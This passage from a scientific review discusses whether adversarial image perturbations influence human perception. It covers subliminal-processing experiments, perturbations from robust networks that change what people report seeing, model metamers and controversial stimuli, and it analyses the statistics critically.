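These figures are far above chance, and they come from the situation that Elsayed and Mozer describe. But Peirce and Jastrow say that zero confidence meant only that the subject noticed no preference when attending as closely as he conveniently could, not that he felt nothing. The confidence scale also drifted. When Jastrow moved to the smaller weights, his confidence fell sharply even though his judgments had become more precise. Peirce and Jastrow attribute this to his no longer remembering what a 60 g change felt like. The share of answers he marked zero rose from 57% to 93%. The weaker stimuli must account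 for some of that rise, but a shift in his criterion would explain the rest.

According to a footnote in the paper, Jastrow had also unconsciously come to keep count of the two kinds of trial and to answer accordingly. Each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, so the count could help him predict the later cards. Someone who kept a perfect tally of an evenly split pack of 24 would be right about 61% of the time by counting alone. To do this well, Jastrow would have needed to know the right answers to earlier trials. The footnote does not mention Peirce, so counting is less likely to have affected Peirce's 62%.

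Modern experiments on vision usually hide the stimulus with a mask. In *Unconscious processing of invisible visual stimuli*, Song and Yao (2016) showed a test stimulus to one eye and a mask to the other, then asked people to identify the stimulus and report whether they had been aware of it. People identified stimuli better than chance even when they reported no awareness that anything was there. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* found that people can make only limited use of such information. With masked stimuli, they were correct 58% of the time in simple decisions and 54% when they had to combine the hidden information with something they could see. When the decision also required a logical inference, accuracy was not reliably above chance.

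Hidden signals do not always affect confidence as Elsayed and Mozer's account would suggest. In *Measuring Intuition*, Lufityanto, Donkin and Pearson presented hidden emotional information while people made an unrelated visual decision, and both accuracy and confidence rose. In an earlier experiment involving two of the same researchers, people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right while bright dots, spinning around the centre of gaze, kept the drifting dots from awareness. The hidden motion improved accuracy but did not change confidence. This result is the closest match to the claim about adversarial images, though the hidden signal was motion, which people judge easily when they can see it.

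### The sceptical case

Most of these experiments rely on people's own reports to establish that they were unaware, so the criterion problem applies. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* makes the same point about confidence ratings, which may be low because people lack knowledge or because they answer cautiously. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, add that two thresholds can differ because the tasks used to measure them differ, for example when people report whether a digit appeared in one task and which digit it was in the other. They recommend asking whether an observer who was aware of all the evidence could have produced the same results.

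Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, ran the experiment that sceptics rely on most. Nine people each completed 2,600 trials, and three of them repeated the task with feedback and a different order of questions. In one part of each trial, a striped patch tilted left or right appeared for 33–40 milliseconds between masks. In the other part, the masks surrounded a blank. People had to name a tilt for both parts and bet on the answer they trusted more. Nobody can do better than chance on a blank, so a person who perceives the tilt without any awareness should name it correctly more than half the time but bet on the blank as often as on the patch.

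That pattern did not appear. As soon as people could name the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the right part of the trial better than chance. When they named 75% of tilts correctly, they bet on the part with the patch about 69% of the time. This shortfall need not reflect partial unawareness, because a simulated ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of its evidence, showed it too. Naming the tilt involves the noise in one part of the trial, whereas betting involves the noise in both. Results were similar when people judged which part had looked more visible instead of betting.

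Peters and Lau count any useful hunch as awareness, even one with nothing visual about it. Someone who thinks awareness requires a visual experience could reject that definition, but would then have difficulty explaining the answers to the visibility question. The experiment's limited precision is a more serious problem here. The ideal observer accounted for 56.5% of the variation in people's behaviour, while a version with slightly noisier bets, which imitates a slight loss of awareness, accounted for 56.3%. Each person also did as few as 200 trials at a given contrast, enough to measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points either way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about signals that yield 52% accuracy.

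Specialists seem to share some of the doubt. In an informal online survey by Peters and Lau, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think anyone had demonstrated it convincingly. The figures were almost the same among those who had published on the subject.

In blindsight, the best-known clinical case, some people with damage to V1 deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess what is there well above chance. Sceptics suspect that these patients have dim, degraded conscious vision that they don't call seeing. The same doubt applies to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task say afterwards that they never noticed an unexpected object. A single yes-or-no question at the end cannot distinguish people who saw nothing from people who saw something but were unsure.

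Priming experiments, in which a hidden picture changes how fast people respond to a later, visible one, also raise a statistical problem. People seem unable to identify the hidden picture when asked, so researchers have often inferred that reaction times contain information that people cannot consciously access. Suppose that the hidden picture makes responses 10 milliseconds faster, while response times vary by 100 milliseconds from trial to trial. With thirty people doing 200 trials each, that difference would easily be significant, yet guessing the hidden picture from a single reaction time would be right on only 52% of trials. A person who identified the picture directly on 52% of trials would have just as much information, but in a short test that score would look like chance. Reaction times would appear to contain more information only because they were averaged over many more trials.

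### What the adversarial experiments measured

In Experiment 4, people answered a direct question about the content of the perturbation, "Which image looks more cat-like?", better than chance. This result does not depend on reaction times or on people's denials. Traditionally, researchers accepted an influence as unconscious only if people showed no sensitivity to it when asked directly. By that strict standard, even the perturbations at ε = 2 are not subliminal.

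A looser standard, based on what people say they experienced, leaves the question open. In the procedure Veerabadran and colleagues describe, people chose the left or right picture once per trial and did not rate their confidence or awareness. The paper also states that it does not investigate whether people process a picture's main content separately from the faint signal added to it. The remark that choices felt arbitrary comes from Elsayed and Mozer's later article for general readers, which does not say how many people were asked or how the question was worded. That remark is an informal report, and the experiments cannot support a claim that the influence is unconscious.

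A feeling of arbitrariness would not show unawareness at this signal strength either. An ideal observer with complete access to evidence that allows only 52% accuracy should have almost no confidence, because its answers are barely better than guesses. If its choices were sorted by the strength of the evidence, it would be right on about 53% of the stronger half and 51% of the weaker half, so it could accurately say "I was more or less guessing." Elsayed and Mozer are probably right that people use signals they have no confidence in, but we would expect low confidence whether or not those signals reach awareness.

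At larger budgets, people may also see the perturbation without seeing what it resembles. A person can notice speckle on an omelette at ε = 16 without knowing that it makes the omelette more cat-like to a network. An experiment on awareness would therefore have to ask people whether they notice the resemblance.

### An experiment that would settle it

Copying Peters and Lau's design, with a pair of pictures carrying mirrored perturbations in place of the blank, would fail for signals this weak. The mirrored pair produces misleading impressions about as strong as the real ones, so an ideal observer scoring 52% would bet on the real pair only about 50.04% of the time, which no feasible experiment could distinguish from chance.

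A better design would use two informative pairs. A participant would choose the more cat-like omelette, then the more cat-like picture of something else, such as a traffic light, and then say which of the two choices they trusted more. If people have access to the evidence behind their choices, the trusted choices should be correct more often than the others. For an ideal observer scoring 52%, the gap would be about 1.7 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly 14,000 trials, which is feasible online. Where people score 57%, about the average for the three larger budgets, the gap would be nearly six points and 1,200 trials would be enough. Half of the trials should ask about the other target class, such as "truck", to control for people simply preferring the more distorted picture, as Experiment 4 does.

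The signal's influence would be unconscious in a sense that most sceptics could accept if people's choices beat chance, the choices they trusted were no more accurate than the rest, and the data were precise enough to rule out the gap in accuracy that an ideal observer would show between the two. A gap close to the ideal observer's would mean that people had access to the signal, however vague it felt.

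Confidence alone may not be enough. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* that confidence does not always track what people experience. Participants should therefore say, in separate blocks, which pair contained the more visible hint of a cat. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* provides a model for the wording. For each of two successive displays, its 12 volunteers judged whether the upper of two bars stood to the left or right of the lower one. They then said in which display the offset had felt more visible, without knowing that one display had no offset.

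### Outside the laboratory

Nobody has shown that a perturbation of this kind changes a decision that matters to anyone. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect on each person could become reliable across a population, especially since software can produce the altered pictures automatically, and they ask whether an attack could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. A two-point bias would move 20,000 choices in a million, but only if people were otherwise evenly split and compared two versions of one picture side by side, as they did in the experiment but rarely do in real life. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has since February 2025 banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. For the ban to apply, the technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion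 of behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give as examples images flashed too briefly to register and images hidden inside other pictures. An adversarial perturbation could resemble the second example, and the ban covers techniques that are manipulative without being subliminal, so the dispute over awareness might not decide a case. The impaired decision and the significant harm would be harder to prove, and the slight bias measured in the experiment is not evidence of either.

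## Perturbations from adversarially trained networks that change what people see

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks influence people only slightly, bringing forced choices to 52% at ε = 2. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo of MIT showed that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks can make people name a different animal. In the title of their paper, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, "robustified ANNs" are adversarially trained networks, and a "wormhole" is a small change to a picture that makes people see it as something else.

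Four convolutional networks (ResNet-50s) guided the perturbations. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The starting photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs or insects. The researchers used projected gradient descent on each network to move a photograph either away from its class (an untargeted attack) or toward one of the other eight (a targeted attack). The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and then chose one of the nine class names with no time limit.

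When untargeted attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 used a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. An attack that merely made the animal unrecognisable would produce the same result, because a person guessing at random among nine names would miss the original class 89% of the time. The targeted attacks are better evidence, because people chose the prescribed class about 60% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. Even 11% is a high baseline, since people made errors on only 11.6% of the unaltered photographs, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong classes.

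The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers at the same budget. Random noise of the same L2 size raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Blending each photograph with one from the target class until the change reached the budget did not move people toward the target either. The network trained at a budget of 3 produced the most efficient perturbations, which needed a size of only about 9 to bring the target's share of answers to 10%.

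Adversarial training probably has this effect because it makes a network withstand tiny changes that form no pattern a person would recognise. Thousands of such changes can flip an ordinary network's label, but an adversarially trained network gives a new label only when something more substantial in the picture changes, such as a muzzle or a patch of fur. The perturbations in this experiment were up to ten times the size that the best guide network was trained to withstand, so they still changed its labels. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that similar methods also shift the activity of neurons in macaques.

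At a budget of 20, the disruption was about as strong when people viewed an image for 800 milliseconds as when they viewed it for 200. In the 2018 experiment with ordinary networks, by contrast, the original subject usually became obvious again when people could keep looking.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network that had the same design and training as the guide but different random starting weights. With adversarially trained networks, people needed about twice the perturbation budget to be disrupted at the same rate. With ordinary networks, a tiny perturbation disrupted the second network, while people hardly reacted to any budget up to 30. As in the paired-picture experiments, the second network had more in common with the guide than people do, so the factor of two may overstate the remaining difference between people and networks.

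The targeted attacks also worked on other starting pictures. People chose the target 51% of the time for photographs of the same nine classes from a different source, 55% for arbitrary photographs and 70% for pure random noise. The last figure shows a weakness of forced choice. Gaziv and colleagues say that attacks starting from noise often failed to produce a convincing picture of the target. When a picture contains nothing else recognisable, a faint resemblance to a frog is enough for people to answer "frog".

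### What a budget of 30 amounts to

Gaziv and colleagues call perturbations of up to 30 "low-norm", meaning small in L2 size. Other papers call a change small when no pixel value moves by more than 2, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. To compare the two, we can convert the L2 budget into a root-mean-square change, a kind of average over all the values in the image. If n is the number of values, then

root-mean-square change = (L2 size) / √n

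The pictures had 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 levels on a 0–255 scale. Conversely, an L∞ budget of ε levels allows an L2 size of at most (ε/255) × √n on the 0–1 scale, where n is the number of values.

| Change | L2 size, for 224 × 224 pixels on a 0–1 scale | Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 |
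|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget of 2 (the smallest that Veerabadran and colleagues used) | at most 3 | at most 2 |
| L∞ budget of 16 (the largest that they used in paired pictures) | at most 24 | at most 16 |
| L2 budget of 3 (training of the best guide network) | 3 | 2 |
| L2 budget of 30 (main result of Gaziv and colleagues) | 30 | 20 |
| Typical distance between two different photographs | about 130 | about 85 |

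A change averaging 20 levels is visible, so the experiment does not show that imperceptible changes make people see a different animal. But visibility alone doesn't explain the result. People still named pictures correctly when the perturbations came from ordinary networks and had an L∞ allowance of 16. A perturbation that uses that full allowance has four-fifths of the L2 size of one with an L2 norm of 30.

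Unlike an L∞ budget, an L2 budget lets an attack leave the background alone and make much larger changes where they matter. Since 30² is 900, a budget of 30 would allow 900 values, or 300 pixels in all three colours, to go from black to white. At half that contrast, it would cover 1,200 pixels, enough for a line one pixel wide and more than five times as long as the picture is wide. A person could draw a recognisable animal with such a line. The attacks rework existing shapes and textures, which is subtler than drawing, but a "low-norm" perturbation can still add a lot of new content.

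Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because random noise of that size barely affects people. That standard is lenient, because noise spreads its changes evenly and almost never forms a shape, so people can tolerate far more of it than of a purposeful change. Security researchers usually want perturbations that nobody would notice, and the demonstration page for *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* gives L2 budgets of 3 or less as typical of such work. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, the researchers showed participants a picture at an L∞ budget of 8 as an example of "highly perturbed".

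### Fooled, or reading the picture correctly

Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the original photograph, but that label describes the picture before it was perturbed. If someone painted a convincing dog over a photograph of a bird, we would say that viewers who answered "dog" were right, and a large enough perturbation could change the picture just as much.

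The effect of viewing time favours this reading, because people usually correct a misperception when they can look for longer. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and people could not answer "both" or "neither", so someone who saw a bird with a dog's face had to pick one. Some pictures do seem to contain evidence for two classes. When the researchers perturbed photographs toward a pair of classes at once, such as frog and bird, people often divided their answers between the two.

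In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory approached the same problem from machine learning. They wanted to know why robust networks still failed on many of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Their best network correctly labelled 73.7% of the photographs under attack at an L∞ budget of 8, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network.

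The three people were right on about 64% of these pictures on average, well below their accuracy on the same photographs before the attack. The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the team says these pictures clearly depict the wrong class. The rest were ambiguous, because people could no longer recognise the original object but did not agree with the network on a new one.

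The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, which may explain why such a small perturbation budget was enough. At that resolution a horse is a few coloured patches, so an attack has little visual evidence to counteract. The attack also targeted a highly robust network, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that a network's robustness is what makes its perturbations affect people.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect scores on this test are impossible, because the attack sometimes creates pictures that no longer fit their labels. They estimate human accuracy at 90.5%, assuming that people would be right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. Their formula for how robustness grows with computing power also levels off near 90%. However, the human estimate rests on three raters who knew the purpose of the study, and on pictures designed to fool one network. An attack aimed at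 people directly would presumably lower human accuracy further. The results support checking labels after an attack more strongly than they support the exact ceiling. When the team removed the 727 invalid pictures, the same network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Similarly, in November 2024 the researcher Stanislav Fort showed a lecture audience two hand-picked pictures from his attacks on multi-resolution classifiers, again at an L∞ budget of 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the audience, choosing from a short list, mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the classifiers had. The note also reports that an earlier attack on the same system could exceed its stated budget. It started each round from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so after 20 rounds a nominal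 limit of 8 could become a change of 160.

Whether to call people "fooled" matters a great deal for a security benchmark, which should not penalise a network for labelling a picture by what it now shows. It matters less for comparing people with networks. The adversarially trained network's gradient led to a change that people also took as evidence for the new class, which ordinary networks' gradients did not do at this budget. Robust networks and people may still differ greatly in other ways, since perturbations can transfer between systems that agree only in part. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that robust networks still classify images differently from people when the images are built to expose such differences.

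### Perturbations that help people learn

If these perturbations contain real features of a class, they should be able to make a picture easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* by perturbing photographs toward their correct class, using a robust ResNet-50 as the guide. Their 62 participants saw animals from 16 classes for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions perturbed with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they altered the pictures more.

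The researchers then used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. Learners saw 128 training pictures and were shown the correct answer after each one. In the assisted group, the first pictures carried perturbations with an L2 budget of 8, about 5 levels on average if the pictures had the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The budget halved after every 16 pictures, and the last 32 pictures were unaltered. The assisted group also began with pictures that the network scored as easy. Everyone then took the same test on 40 new, unaltered pictures, without feedback.

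On the moth task, accuracy was 60% in the assisted group and 47% in the control group; guessing would give 25%. On the skin lesion task, accuracy was 47% and 38%, respectively. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33–72% across the three tasks, but these are increases in the margin above chance, not in accuracy itself. Assisted learners also finished training 20–23% sooner, with the same number of pictures.

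This bears on the dispute about whether the perturbations fool people. The test pictures were unaltered, so learning an artefact of the perturbations would not have helped. The altered pictures must have directed learners' attention to features of real moths and lesions. For example, one of the moth species has a distinctive dot on each wing, which the perturbations enlarged.

Perturbing pictures without selecting easy ones raised accuracy to 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions, but choosing easier pictures, leaving them unaltered and showing them in shuffled order, gave the same results. Combining perturbation and selection did not reliably improve accuracy over either one alone, though it shortened training further. The perturbations worked less well in shuffled order (53% and 39%), so part of their benefit came from moving from exaggerated examples to ordinary ones.

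Talbot and colleagues warn that the method should not yet be used in medical training. At large perturbation budgets, harmless moles all came to resemble smooth, uniform blobs, which makes them easy to tell from melanoma but hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin pictures also came from people with pale skin. A perturbation toward "melanoma" could therefore teach students to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin, and doctors already tend to diagnose it later in people with darker skin.

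### Predicting and steering individual people

All these experiments pool answers from many people. Two later projects test whether a model can capture how one person's judgments differ from everyone else's.

In the more recent study, *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used arrangements made by eight people, who each placed the same 100 photographs inside a circle with similar ones close together. An existing model, DreamSim, represents each picture as 1,792 numbers and uses them to predict how alike two pictures look to people in general. The researchers learned separate weights on these numbers for each person, then used the personal versions to adjust models of that person's brain activity. The adjusted models matched people's own arrangements better than models adjusted with the general version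 did. They also reproduced which people made similar judgments, which the general version could not do. The study shows that personal differences can be measured, but with only eight people, it is far from providing a reliable method for predicting anyone's judgments.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to make two people see the same picture differently. They used an image generator to produce handwritten digits on the border between two classes, for example by steering it toward pictures that one classifier would classify as a 3 and another as a 7. After excluding careless participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people to nearly 20,000 of these digits. Training classifiers on these answers improved their predictions of people's answers by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about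 five points for that person, and helped for 241 of the 246 people.

In the second stage, 18 people in a laboratory each labelled 500 digits, and the researchers trained a separate model for each person. For each pair of people, they then generated about 180 new digits that one person's model classified as one digit and the other's as another. The share of pictures on which the two people chose different digits from the intended pair rose by only about three percentage points from the first round. Among those pictures, the share on which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. If chance decided who gave which answer in the first round, that share rose from about 50% to about 62%.

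This control is real but modest, and the task was unusually favourable. The digits were ambiguous by design, so a small perturbation could change an answer, and some of the disagreement between people must arise because individuals don't always give the same answer to the same digit. The method also needed hundreds of answers from each person in advance. Wei and colleagues report that their models also predicted individual answers better for photographs, but they tested steering people in opposite directions only on digits.

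## Images synthesised to separate human from machine judgments

Most experiments described so far changed a photograph that people could recognise. Researchers can also have a program build an image from scratch, guided by a network's responses, and then ask people what it shows. People and networks give the same label to most ordinary photographs, so images unlike any photograph are better for finding differences. However, the researchers decide which images to keep and which answers to offer, and both decisions strongly affect how much agreement they find.

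### Patterns that a network labels with confidence

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce "fooling images". The algorithm makes many variants of an image, keeps those that raise a network's score for a class, and repeats. The results include slanted lines that the network confidently labels "baseball" and coloured static that it labels "robin". Nguyen and colleagues thought some of these patterns were unrecognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone tested that assumption in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019).

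In Zhou and Firestone's most demanding task, people saw 48 patterns one at a time and chose from the 48 labels AlexNet had given the patterns. One group guessed what the machine had answered, and another was asked "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of the first group and 90% of the second agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same answers in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that people agreed with the machine on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected by chance.

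Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. Someone who picks labels at random will match the machine on one of the 48 patterns, on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. Under this rule, a person with two matches counts as much as a person with 48. The average participant had just under five matches, and none of the 335 reached 24.

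A low rate of matching is enough to produce a high count. If every person has a 10% chance of matching the machine on each pattern, the probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k patterns out of 48. This gives 0.6% of people with no match, 3.4% with one and 96% with two or more, so the rule would report that 98% of people agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded participants would reach about 45%.

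The same difference appears throughout the original experiments:

| What people saw | Choices | Average share of images matched | Chance | Share of people counted as agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% | 98% |
| Fooling patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| Fooling patterns, guessing the machine's answer | 48 | 10% | 2% | 88% |
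| Fooling patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| Photographs perturbed in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% | 87% |
| Perturbed 3D objects | 2 | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone preferred to count people because raw accuracy also depends on attention and motivation. Their count is a fair way to show that people do better than chance, which they clearly do, but it is a poor measure of how much people and networks have in common.

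The average also depends on the labels people can choose from. One of the patterns is a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano". Among random alternatives, "volcano" may be the only label that suggests something orange and glowing. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" beside it. Across ten patterns with alternatives chosen this way, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 49.8% with random alternatives. The network, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, had given its label for each pattern a probability above 99%.

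The 28.5% figure depends on the competing labels, which the researchers picked by eye to share features with each pattern. Tempting enough alternatives could push agreement below chance, and in a later experiment they did. The comparison does show that people could use colour and curvature to narrow the answer down to a group of labels, but rarely to the one the network gave. Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out this explanation by having people choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, the scores for the other labels barely differ, so its second choice may not be the alternative that tempts people most.

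Agreement also varied with the choice of pattern. The original collection contained five patterns for each class. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues compared the patterns that people had judged most and least like the class. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers made their own static-like images by following a network's gradient, people matched none of them to the right class more often than chance.

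Their last experiment used 20 patterns whose labels ten networks largely agreed on. When people chose among competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing. A perturbation or pattern can therefore transfer widely among networks without transferring to people.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They did not claim that people recognise the patterns. A standard classifier's output cannot represent this distinction, because softmax always divides the full probability among its classes and none of them is "nothing in particular". This output format causes some of the network's strange confidence. People in a forced choice face the same restriction, so their above-chance scores are weak evidence of recognition.

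### Images with the same activity as a photograph

A network's representation discards much of the information in an image, and labels alone do not reveal what is missing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the missing information directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same activity at a chosen stage of a network.

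1. Give the network a photograph x and record its activity aₖ(x) at stage k, where a stage is a layer or a block of layers.
2. Start a new image x′ as white noise and measure how far its activity is from the recorded activity.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the pixels of x′ so that this distance shrinks, and repeat until the two nearly match.

Apart from a scaling factor, the procedure solves

minimise ‖aₖ(x′) − aₖ(x)‖₂ over the pixels of x′

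In a network that runs only forward, two images that produce the same activity at one stage also produce the same activity at every later stage and get the same label. If the network discards only what people also ignore, people should recognise every metamer of an elephant photograph as an elephant. The metamers need not look identical to the photograph, because a network trained only to name objects doesn't have to keep details that don't affect the name.

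People saw each image, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Human recognition fell at later stages for all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, and by the last stage it was close to the chance rate of one in 16. Many of these late metamers look like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Neither labelled training nor a preference for texture can therefore explain why people fail to recognise the late metamers.

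This failure is the opposite of the one revealed by ordinary adversarial examples, where a network is too sensitive to changes people barely notice. With a metamer, the network is not sensitive enough, because its activity stays the same even though the picture has changed beyond recognition, and fixing one of these faults does not necessarily fix the other.

People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks much better than those from standard networks, whereas training on random noise of the same size did not help. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late network layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks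 about equally well. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other had a first stage that imitated V1. The first network's metamers were much easier to recognise. How well a network's activity predicted brain recordings also did not reliably indicate how recognisable its metamers were.

It is harder to tell whether metamers separate machines from people or only one network from all other observers, human and machine. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, and the metamers that people failed to recognise were usually unrecognisable to the other networks too. None of the other networks recognised many of the metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Many of a network's invariances are therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these.

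People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can check for them in the same way without gradients from a person's brain. *MAME* (2026) instead uses people's perceptual judgments to guide the search for human metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition systems need not have such peculiarities, since changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks. This makes it plausible that people have fewer than networks do, but does not show that they have none.

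Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, preserves only the network's label. The method reverses the usual attack by lowering the loss for the correct class y while forcing the image to move at least a distance ε from the original:

minimise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence with ε as high as 16. An ε of 16 is an average change of about 74 levels out of 255, compared with 20 for the main perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered photographs to 8% at the largest change. The 8% is one correct answer out of 12, and people chose "cannot tell" for most of the others.

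Borji analysed only images that the network still labelled correctly, so the network's 100% accuracy follows from the selection. People's failure does not, but they did just as badly on photographs with random noise of the same size (5% correct). The pilot therefore cannot show that the computed change harms human recognition more than random noise does. A second network, not used to make the images, labelled 48.5% of them correctly, so here too, much of the surviving information was useful only to the first network.

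### Making two models disagree

A metamer or fooling image tests one network at a time. To find out which of several networks best models human vision, researchers need images on which the networks differ, and few ordinary test photographs meet this need. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of how a network can match or exceed another's accuracy without being a better model of human vision. Owners photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell the two groups apart by traces the cameras leave in the image, and be more accurate than a network that uses the animals' appearance, as people do.

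Their solution was to synthesise controversial stimuli, images to which two models confidently give different labels. Suppose that model A should answer "7" and model B should answer "3". The score of an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }

The score is high only if all four quantities are high. If A gives "7" a probability of 0.95 but B gives "3" only 0.60, the score cannot exceed 0.60 until the search raises B's probability for "3". Golan and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so a model could assign high probabilities to several digits in one image or to none. Starting from white noise, they changed the pixels to raise a smooth version of this score and kept images that scored at least 0.75.

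People cannot agree with both models about such an image, so their answer always counts against at least one of them. An adversarial attack assumes that the altered image still shows what it originally showed, which was false for some of the pictures Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. This method does not need that assumption, because people decide what an image shows after the search has finished.

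The first experiment compared nine models of digit recognition. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, giving each of the ten digits a probability from 0% to 100%. They could rate all ten at 0%, which avoids the main weakness of the experiments on fooling images. This option mattered because the images synthesised for pairs of ordinary classifiers were mostly meaningless patterns. One network might confidently classify such a pattern as a 7 and the other as a 3, while people saw no digit in it. A second experiment used the same method with 60 people and seven models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

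A generative classifier best predicted people's ratings of digits. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns only what distinguishes the classes. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and scores a new image by how well it fits each one, so it can reject a pattern that fits none. On CIFAR-10, the best model combined the two kinds of training, and two adversarially trained networks came next. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

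Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative element, but the evidence depends on the mixture of images. Controversial images made up nearly 90% of both the digit and CIFAR-10 sets, so they largely determined the overall rankings. On the ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative model that ranked first overall. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a discriminative network first trained on ImageNet. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the top-ranked model's lead over the adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant.

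### Four robust networks and sixty people

Reznik and colleagues extended the method to full-sized ImageNet classifiers in 2026. They chose four highly robust, adversarially trained networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers. When Golan and colleagues had synthesised images to make robust networks disagree with each other, people could not recognise many of the results. Unrecognisable images are a less direct test of where a classifier draws the boundary between, say, a lion and a frog, because it was never trained to separate lions from meaningless patterns.

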